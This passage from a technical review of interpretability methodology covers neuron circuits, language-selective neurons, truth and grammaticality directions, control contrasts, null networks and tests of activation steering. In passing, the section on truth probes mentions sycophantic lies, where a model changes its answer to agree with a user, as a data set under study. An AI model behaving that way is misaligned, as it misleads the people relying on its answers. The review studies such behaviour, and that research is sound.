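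contribution ≈ change in the neuron's activity × effect of its activity on the preference

The first factor is the neuron's response when the subject changes from singular to plural. The second measures whether the preference depends on that response. If it doesn't, the neuron contributes nothing, however large its response.

The team kept the neurons with the largest contributions and tested this set, or circuit, on new sentences. They first replaced the activity of every neuron outside the circuit with its average and measured the fraction of the preference that remained, which they call faithfulness. They then replaced only the neurons in the circuit. The fraction that remains in this case is called completeness, and it should be close to zero. If a model's preference is 4 with all neurons intact and 0 with all of them replaced, a circuit that preserves 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95.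 If 0.2 remains after the circuit is replaced, its completeness is 0.05.

A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. The completeness result is evidence against backups, because if neurons outside the circuit could take over its job, much of the preference would have survived without it.

Circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents, partly because those comparisons counted the coordinates of a layer's output, which mix the activity of its neurons, rather than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues found that circuits in those coordinates needed about 100 times as many units, so the same behaviour can look local or widely distributed depending on which units the researcher counts. The rest of the improvement over earlier results came from a better way of estimating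 each unit's contribution.

They also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Here, they found that 257 neurons contributed strongly, and they sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. One neuron seemed to be involved in moving from a state to its capital. Adjusting it alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried. The evidence for the other neurons is less direct. They chose the 23 by hand, and suppressing one of the six groups did not change the top answer. They acknowledge that circuits of this size are still too large for people to interpret easily.

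Neurons that respond to particular languages are a second example. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of each neuron's activity in seven languages. It selects a neuron if its activity for one language, or for a small group of languages, overlaps very little with its activity for the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method selected 2,972 neurons for single languages, fewer than 1% of the total. The number depends partly on a cut-off that the researchers chose.

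To disable the neurons for a language, the team replaced their activity with its average over the other languages. The model's error on the target language rose by about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, so the probability it gave to the correct next token typically fell to 30% of what it had been. On other languages, the probability fell by less than 1%. In a reading test where guessing would score 25%, accuracy in the target language fell by about 5 percentage points from an average of 47%, while accuracy in the others barely changed.

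Chinese was an exception, since disabling its single-language neurons had almost no effect. Most of the neurons associated with Chinese also responded to another language, usually Japanese. Disabling 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the error by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese.

The selected neurons' activity differs strongly between languages, so replacing it changes it a lot. Changing any neurons that much might do as much damage. The team tested this by shifting the activity of random neurons from the same layers by as many standard deviations as the selected neurons, typically around two. The error rose by only 0.013, about 1% of the original effect, and by the same amount for the target language and the others. This is a much stronger control than removing the least active units, because it holds the size of the disturbance constant.

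The contrast with the image classifiers is smaller than it seems. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured damage to the whole task, so backup units or gains on other classes could hide a unit's role. The language study disabled hundreds of neurons together and measured the damage to each language separately. Those neurons were also far more selective than most of the units counted as selective in a typical study. In a large study, a d of 0.1 is enough for statistical significance, but there is no evidence in the language results that neurons with such small differences would matter.

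### Few causes, many responses

A small causal set is compatible with 90% of neurons responding, or even all of them, because a neuron's contribution is its response multiplied by its effect on the answer. Suppose that truth shifts all 4,096 neurons in a layer by 0.1 standard deviations. With 10,000 true and 10,000 false statements, practically all of these shifts are statistically significant. Suppose also that the model's answer depends on 100 of the neurons with a weight of 1, and on the other 3,996 with weights of 0.01 that are as often negative as positive. If the 100 neurons all push the answer in the same direction, together they move it by 100 × 0.1 × 1 = 10. The contributions of the others mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.06 in either direction.

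Replacing the hundred neurons with their averages would remove almost the whole effect, while replacing all the others would remove almost none. But every neuron has a d of 0.1, so no analysis of selectivity could identify the hundred. The researcher would have to measure effects on the output, as Arora and colleagues did.

A small set of neurons that the network relies on can itself cause the widespread response. If 200 neurons in an early layer compute whether a statement is true, the residual stream carries the result to every later layer. Nearly all the later neurons could then respond to truth, even if the model used only a few of them to produce its answer.

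The network may instead rely on all the units equally. If all 4,096 neurons contributed equally to the answer, a localiser that kept the top 1% would select 41 of them, and replacing their activations with their averages would remove only 1% of the effect. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use its representation of truth, when it actually depends on the whole axis. If ablating the most selective neurons has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the axis. A proper test would change the activity along the axis itself.

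## How can an axis be shown to be specific to its contrast?

Moving activity along an axis can show whether the network uses it, but the researcher in the truth study also claims that the axis is specific to truth. A specific axis should also be shared, meaning that truth shifts activity in the same direction for statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and arithmetic. And it should be distinctive, meaning that activity moves further along it when truth changes than when topic, length or something else changes.

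Each of these conditions needs its own tests, because an axis can meet one and fail another. An axis for surprise might be the same for every kind of statement and strongly affect the model's answers, but it wouldn't be distinctive to truth. A direction that separates true from false arithmetic and responds to nothing else could be distinctive, and the model could use it, but it wouldn't be shared across kinds of statement.

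### Comparing directions across kinds of input

Two averages always define one direction, so a mean difference computed from all the statements together can't show whether different kinds of statement share an axis. The researcher has to compute a separate mean difference for each kind and compare their directions.

Two hypothetical layers each have three neurons, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. In one layer, truth shifts activity in nearly the same direction for every kind of statement. In the other, truth shifts the activity of a different neuron for each kind.

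| | One axis | Bundle of unrelated differences |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for cities | (2, 2, 1) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Mean difference for Spanish | (2, 1, 2) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Mean difference for arithmetic | (1, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Mean difference for all statements together | (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Cosine between any two kinds | 0.89 | 0 |
| Singular values | 5, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Accuracy of the cities direction on cities | 93% | 93% |
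| Accuracy of the cities direction on arithmetic | 91% | 50% |

Pooling the statements gives the same direction in both layers, and all three neurons respond in both. The layers differ in their cosines and in transfer, which is the accuracy of a direction on a kind of statement it was not fitted to. The singular values summarise all the differences together: their squares give how much of the differences' total squared length lies along the best single direction, the next-best perpendicular one, and so on. The best direction accounts for 25/27, or 93%, in the one-axis layer and for 33% in the bundle, which is the lowest share possible with three kinds. Reversing the sign of a difference leaves the singular values unchanged, so the researcher should also check that no cosine is negative.

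Measured cosines need a benchmark, because sampling noise lowers them. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with independent noise and D = 3, two estimates of the same axis, each from 1,000 statements per side, would have a cosine of only about 9/(9 + 8.2) = 0.52. A cosine of 0.5 between the city and arithmetic directions would then be about as high as could be expected even if they shared the same axis. The researcher can estimate this ceiling by computing the cosine between two directions from separate sets of city statements.

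Several studies have found low cosines. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes for whether a model's answer was correct mostly had cosines below 0.5 across tasks. The exception was a pair of trivia data sets with a cosine above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the mean-difference direction for hallucinations, or made-up answers, was largely the same within a single data set but had cosines of at most 0.154 between data sets. These results suggest a bundle, but the paper points out that the data sets may differ in the type of hallucination or only in their prompts, formatting and labels. Consistency within a data set can't distinguish these explanations, because the format is also constant there.

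The same paper compares its cosines with the 0.013 expected for random vectors in about 4,000 dimensions. That baseline is probably too low. If most of the variance lies in about 100 directions, even unrelated differences could have typical cosines of about 1/√100 = 0.1. Cosines between mean differences for unrelated properties of the same texts would give a more realistic baseline.

### Failed transfer and joint probes

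Poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared axis. Suppose the mean difference is (2, 2) for ordinary facts and (2, −2) for lies told to please a user. These differences are perpendicular, so a direction fitted to either one can't separate the other. But the direction (1, 0) separates both with 84% accuracy.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes in Llama-3.3-70B to five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). Each probe worked well on the other four types, but the probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which makes a true statement the unexpected one. A probe fitted to that data set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, below the 0.5 expected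 from guessing, so it tended to score false statements above true ones. Yet a single probe fitted to all the data sets did well on every one.

Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even where transfer fails. One clearly does in the sense that a joint probe succeeds, but a joint probe would also succeed on a bundle. In the earlier example of three perpendicular truth axes, one direction was right 81% of the time, and that would rise to 96% if D were 6 for each kind of statement instead of 3. A better test is to fit the direction to every kind but one and try it on the one left out. A direction fitted to cities and Spanish is 91% accurate on arithmetic in the one-axis layer, but 50% accurate in the bundle.

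The team also looked for several general directions by fitting a probe, removing its direction from the activity and fitting another. The first five were perpendicular to one another and accurate across all the data sets. After removing the general directions, the team found others that worked on one data set and were close to chance on the others. They conclude that truth directions range from general to specific.

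However, counting probe directions can exaggerate the number of axes, because a probe's weights also depend on correlated noise. In the two-neuron example from Haufe and colleagues, the mean difference was (3, 0) and the best probe had weights (1, 2). Removing the probe's direction leaves a difference of (2.4, −1.2), from which a second probe, perpendicular to the first, can reach 90% accuracy. A single mean difference has therefore produced two accurate, perpendicular probes.

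To compare probes, Ying and colleagues recommend a cosine weighted by Σ, the matrix of variances and covariances in the test data:

weighted cosine = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa) × (b · Σb))

where a and b are the two probes' weights. Suppose neuron 1 has a variance of 1 and neuron 2 a variance of 0.0001. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, which suggests that they disagree. But neuron 2 hardly varies, so its weight makes almost no difference, and the weighted cosine is 0.995. Across pairs of data sets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

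This result is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of an accurate probe will usually be accurate too. The weighted cosine therefore predicts transfer well, but it adds little independent evidence that the network has one axis.

Even if all the data sets shared exactly the same axis, that wouldn't show that the axis represents truth. An axis for probability could pass all these tests if true statements were more probable than false ones in every data set.

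### Ranking a contrast among others

To test whether an axis is distinctive, the researcher needs control contrasts. The researcher can make these by splitting the same 2,000 statements into two groups of 1,000 by length, by continent, or by whether the subject's name contains an "e". These controls serve the same purpose for an axis as Kording's background null does for a single neuron.

The researcher fits a direction to each control contrast and measures its D on new statements, exactly as for truth. If B is the number of control contrasts and k of them have a D at least as large as truth's, then

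p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

If 3 of 199 controls match or beat truth, p is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 controls. The p-value depends on which controls the researcher includes, so it is best to choose them before looking at the results.

This ranking shows whether truth has an unusually strong effect. It doesn't show whether the truth axis also responds to other properties, so the researcher should measure how far each control contrast moves activity along that axis. This comparison favours truth, because the researcher chose the axis to separate true from false. Truth can therefore easily outrank 199 arbitrary controls, and the important controls are the few that could plausibly explain the result.

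The groups compared in each control also need the same proportion of true statements. If 60% of the long statements and 40% of the short ones are true, and truth shifts activity by 3 along its axis, then length will appear to shift activity by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 along that axis even if length has no effect of its own.

For a close rival such as probability, the researcher needs statements in which the two properties vary separately. Suppose the average positions along the axis are these:

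| | Probable | Improbable |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 1 |
| False | 2 | 0 |

If nearly all the true statements are probable and nearly all the false ones are improbable, the researcher will see a difference of about 3 between true and false statements and attribute it to truth. Using equal numbers of statements for each of the four combinations of truth and probability shows that truth accounts for a difference of 1 and probability for 2.

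### Why shuffled labels and random directions are easy to beat

Many papers compare their result with shuffled labels, which tests only whether the two groups differ at all. An axis found by sorting statements by length would pass this test just as easily as one found by sorting them by truth.

Random directions are just as weak a control, because any direction that carries a real signal is likely to outperform them. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compares directions for answer correctness with 100 pairs of random directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a direction derived from mathematics questions gave a contrast of 0.601 on questions about films, while 95% of the random results lay within 0.075 of zero. The p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 draws.

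*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tests 472 combinations of concept and model by removing a direction and measuring how much less separated the two sets of inputs become. Removing the concept's direction reduced the separation by 66% on average, and in every case by more than removing any of ten random directions. But the concept's direction came from a search for whatever separates those inputs, while a random direction in a wide layer is nearly perpendicular to any given difference, so a direction for the number of letters would pass the same test.

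*SteerCheck* (2026) compares three random controls that preserve different amounts of the data's structure. The first is an arbitrary direction, which preserves only length. The second is a random direction within the eight dimensions where the network's activity varies most. The third starts from pairs of inputs and randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This control preserves the most structure, but it can stay aligned with the original direction. If every pair had the same difference, the flipped average would be a multiple of that difference, and rescaling it to the original length would give the original direction or its opposite. A direction could therefore fail to outperform this control because its pairs are consistent.

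### What control tasks control

A probe might also succeed because it has learned the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that use the activity of ELMo, an early language model, to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be labelled a verb, and "ran" a preposition. Because the labels are random, a language model's activity should not encode them, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

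They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, which is different from the selectivity of a neuron.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was 0.1 points better on the real task and far better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

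Simple probes can memorise too. If 200 country names had unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a mean-difference direction could separate them almost perfectly under any random labelling, because each name's own contribution to its score would be about √(4,096/200) = 4.5 times the standard deviation of the noise from the other names. Such memorisation would not help in the truth study, because every country appears equally often in true and false statements.

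*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task may be trivial because it gives each word a fixed label, which removes the ambiguity of real language, where "run" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the language model's weights were random. A low control score could therefore mean that the activity makes words hard to identify, not that the probe is too simple to memorise their labels. Either way, a control task cannot distinguish truth from a rival property such as surprise, because a probe for either would have the same advantage over random word labels.

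### Grammaticality before and after the error

A researcher can also look for the axis at a point in the sentence before the property appears. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this in 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For example, "These dogs likes to jump" becomes ungrammatical at "likes". They fitted mean-difference directions to activity at that word, at the word before it and at the final punctuation mark. A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels and beat them by at least 5 percentage points.

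All 25 models had successful probes at the critical word and at the end of the sentence, but none had one at the word before the error. At that earlier word, average differences from the shuffled probes ranged from −2.6 to 1.7 points. Li and Kim set the 5-point threshold with these values in mind, which partly explains why no probe succeeded there, but the values themselves are close to zero. This control is informative only when the two sentences already differ before the critical word. If they begin with identical words, a model that reads from left to right has identical activity up to that point, and no probe could separate them.

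The position test rules out earlier differences in wording as the explanation, but it can't separate grammaticality from anything else that changes at the same word, such as how surprising the word is. To address that, Li and Kim fitted probes to unusually probable ungrammatical sentences and unusually improbable grammatical ones. If the probes had relied on probability, they should have failed on ordinary test sentences. The largest average drop in any model was 3.2 percentage points.

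They also used other contrasts as controls. At the end of the sentence, about 56% of the probes fitted to one grammatical data set succeeded when tested on another, or on new sentences from the same one. Only 11% succeeded when grammatical probes were tested on contrasts in plausibility, truth, emotional arousal and similar properties. The direction is therefore much more closely tied to grammar than to these other properties, though it is not exclusive to grammar.

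Subtracting the other properties' directions from the grammatical ones hardly affected accuracy, while subtracting an average of 26 other grammatical directions reduced it to about chance. The first result mostly confirms that the grammatical directions had low cosines with the other properties' directions, since removing one direction from another leaves the second with 99.5% of its length when their cosine is 0.1.

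The evidence for sharing is also good, at least in larger models. Leaving out pairs of data sets on the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about 2 points at the end of the sentence and 4 at the critical word. Probes fitted to English also worked on other languages in Llama models with little loss, but much less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. English probes averaged only about 67% accuracy in the five strongest models. Li and Kim didn't change the activity along the direction, so their experiments can't show whether the models use it.

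### Subtracting attention to the previous word

An attention head that follows a general pattern can look specialised. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model work out which meaning of a word applies. "Lamb" is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so they measured how much attention each head gave to the adjective when processing "lamb".

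The adjective always came immediately before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would score highly even if it had no connection to ambiguity. The correction was to subtract each head's average attention to the previous word throughout the sentence. After this subtraction, 11 of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M still gave significantly more attention to the adjective, with significance corrected for the number of tests.

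The subtraction compares each head with its own baseline instead of with zero, which is a much better test of distinctiveness. But 11 is still a count of significant results, and the subtraction rules out only one alternative explanation. The heads might still attend to adjectives in general, whether or not the noun is ambiguous. To test this, Rivière and Trott suggest comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", since "pork" needs no disambiguation.

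They also changed the position of the adjective, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the smaller Pythia-14M, one of the two main candidate heads then attended to "of" instead, while the other still attended to "friendly". When the clue was a verb or noun instead of an adjective, mostly different heads responded in the small model. In the larger model, some heads attended to the clue in all these versions.

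But disabling six of those heads had almost no effect. The team measured how well the model's internal distances between uses of a word matched human judgements of how related the meanings were. In Pythia-410M, the match explained about 52% of the variation, and disabling the six heads lowered this by only about 0.1 percentage points more than disabling control heads from the same layers. In the best layer, it made no detectable difference. In the small model, where the match explained 15%, the equivalent drop was about 3 points. Other heads may take over in the larger model, as happens in other networks when researchers disable selective units.

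### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found "active" regions because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a version of BERT, an early language model, with entirely random weights. The paper compares the network's average activity on positive and negative film reviews, 300 in total. Without correction, several combinations of layer and principal component correlated significantly with sentiment. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

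Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations but wouldn't explain the probe's accuracy. Information about individual words survives, as in the random transformers that Heap and colleagues studied, and words such as "terrible" are enough to predict sentiment fairly well.

The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many null networks, which have the same architecture but random weights. The researcher runs the whole analysis on each null network, including fitting the probe, and ranks the trained network's result among theirs. The p-value formula is the same as for control contrasts, with null networks in place of contrasts, so 20 null networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048.

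Comparing the probes with 100 random networks gave much weaker results than comparing them with guessing. Probes for sentiment beat guessing in every layer of trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. This fits a result from Hewitt and Liang, whose linear probe was 96.3% accurate on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers.

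A null network can test different things, depending on which parts are random. If all its weights are random, it tests whether training contributed anything. If the word vectors come from the trained model and only the layers above them are random, it tests whether those layers add anything. The paper used this second kind to test how well Pythia-160M represents where places are. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers lowered this to 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network represented location clearly better than the random ones, but most of the location information was already in the word vectors.

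A random rotation of a layer's activity is another possible null. It can test a claim about individual neurons but not one about an axis, because a standard linear probe can rotate its weights to match and keep the same accuracy.

In the truth study, a null network with trained word vectors could well do better than chance. If the vectors for "Paris" and "France" both contain information about location, random non-linear neurons might respond to the match. If the trained network beat such null networks, that would show that its trained layers add something, but they might add information about surprise rather than truth, since training also teaches a model which words are probable. Even if it didn't beat them, it might still use the axis, because a network can use information that was already in its input.

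*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison "a low bar", since several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. This can happen because many probes can be equally accurate, or because the network contains redundancy. In the earlier example of backup neurons A and B, an account that mentions only A predicts every normal answer correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. The two are equally simple, so preferring the simpler account doesn't help. A researcher can instead switch B on for a false statement. The network then answers "true", which the account based on A alone can't predict. Where no available experiment separates the explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

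### Steering along the axis

Researchers often test whether a network uses an axis by steering, which means adding a multiple of the axis's direction to the network's activity and observing how the output changes. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited this method in 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

For each of 24 concepts, they averaged the model's activity on a few sentences about it, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and subtracted the average on neutral sentences to get a direction. They then added this direction while the model completed neutral prompts, and measured the change in the log probability of words related to the concept, such as "Eiffel", relative to words for a matched concept, such as Tokyo.

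Single neurons did badly in comparison. In a representative model, the neurons most selective for a concept had a d′ (a standardised difference much like d) of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them. This fell to about 2 on new sentences, as expected after selecting the best neurons on a small sample. For several concepts, the d′ on new sentences was lower than for pseudo-concepts, a control with no real concept to find.

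Holding one of these neurons at a high value degraded the model's output without making it write about the concept. Adding the direction for the whole population did make it write about the concept. For example, adding a moderate amount of the Paris direction to Llama-3.1-8B changed a story about a woman drinking coffee into one with a view of the Eiffel Tower. This is consistent with the model representing these concepts along directions spread over many neurons. The comparison may not be entirely fair, since one neuron probably has to go far outside its usual range to change the layer as much as a small shift in thousands of them.

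The audit's controls address several ways in which steering can mislead:

- Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength on some concepts and measured the effect on others.
- They set the strength of each push as a fraction of the typical length of the model's activity. With the usual unscaled vectors, the push varied from 12% to 27% of that length between models, and larger models misleadingly seemed easier to steer.
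- They required the Paris direction to favour Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither.
- They compared the results with shuffled or pseudo-concept nulls and reported confidence intervals.

Between 71% and 100% of the concepts passed in the five Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the average effect was significantly positive in all 17 models. Requiring the Tokyo direction to reverse the effect is especially useful because it rules out a direction that merely makes any city more likely.

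The effect of a push depends heavily on its strength. In the Llama example, a push of 20% of the activity's length produced fluent text about Paris, while 35% produced "Parisian Parisian Parisian". A researcher who tested only the stronger push might conclude that the direction only damages the text. Pushes of equal length can also disturb the model by different amounts, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a stricter control for mean-difference steering, scaling random directions so that they disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the real one does. The real directions still had a clear effect on the intended behaviour, while the controls had almost none.

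The audit has other limits. The sentences that define a direction often name the concept, and the audit measures the probability of related words, so the direction might make those words more likely without engaging anything like a concept. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the names out and measuring something other than vocabulary. The directions had less effect for abstract concepts such as freedom and justice than for objects or cities, so the results are a weak guide to directions for truth, which is also abstract. The search for the best layer and strength was coarser in the larger models.

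Another of the audit's findings looks weaker when compared with the null networks. Wu and colleagues could read a linear map of the world from all 17 models, and they call this the only result that every model shared. Their control was shuffled labels, but in Pythia-160M the word vectors alone would have beaten that control.

### What a steering effect can mean

Steering can also change the form of an answer instead of the property behind it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measures the effect of steering under several ways of encoding the answers. Relative to random directions, the average effect was 4.9 with the original answers and zero with reversed ones. A direction that changed only the underlying property should have had the same effect in both cases, and one that promoted only a particular answer should have had the opposite effect after the reversal. An average of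 zero could reflect a mixture of the two. In the truth study, a direction might only make the word "TRUE" more likely. The researcher could check this by asking the model to reply "FALSE" when a statement is true.

Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction is the only one that works, or the one the network normally uses. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares several ways of making vectors that change how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. Vectors from mean differences and vectors from direct optimisation had cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value, yet they had comparable effects on behaviour. At most one of two nearly perpendicular directions can be the axis for the contrast, and both may just push the network towards the same output.

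The most direct evidence on truth is mixed. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions, using their general truth direction and directions specific to single data sets. Most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, by an average of 0.05 on a logarithmic scale. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that the model may use only the specific ones. However, the test favoured directions fitted to facts, while the general direction also included sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction reduced the preference even more. The evidence that the model uses the general direction is therefore weaker than for most of the specific ones, although all the effects were small.

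A small effect can also come from testing one layer at a time. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models represent instructions such as "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly." They removed the instruction from the prompt and copied in the activity it had produced at its last token, from either one layer or two. Copying two layers together improved the correct answer's rank by more than the two separate improvements combined. If two layers each contribute 1 alone but 5 together, single-layer tests will add up to 2 and miss most of the effect. A researcher who steers along a truth axis in one layer and finds little change should therefore try several layers together before concluding that the model doesn't use the axis.
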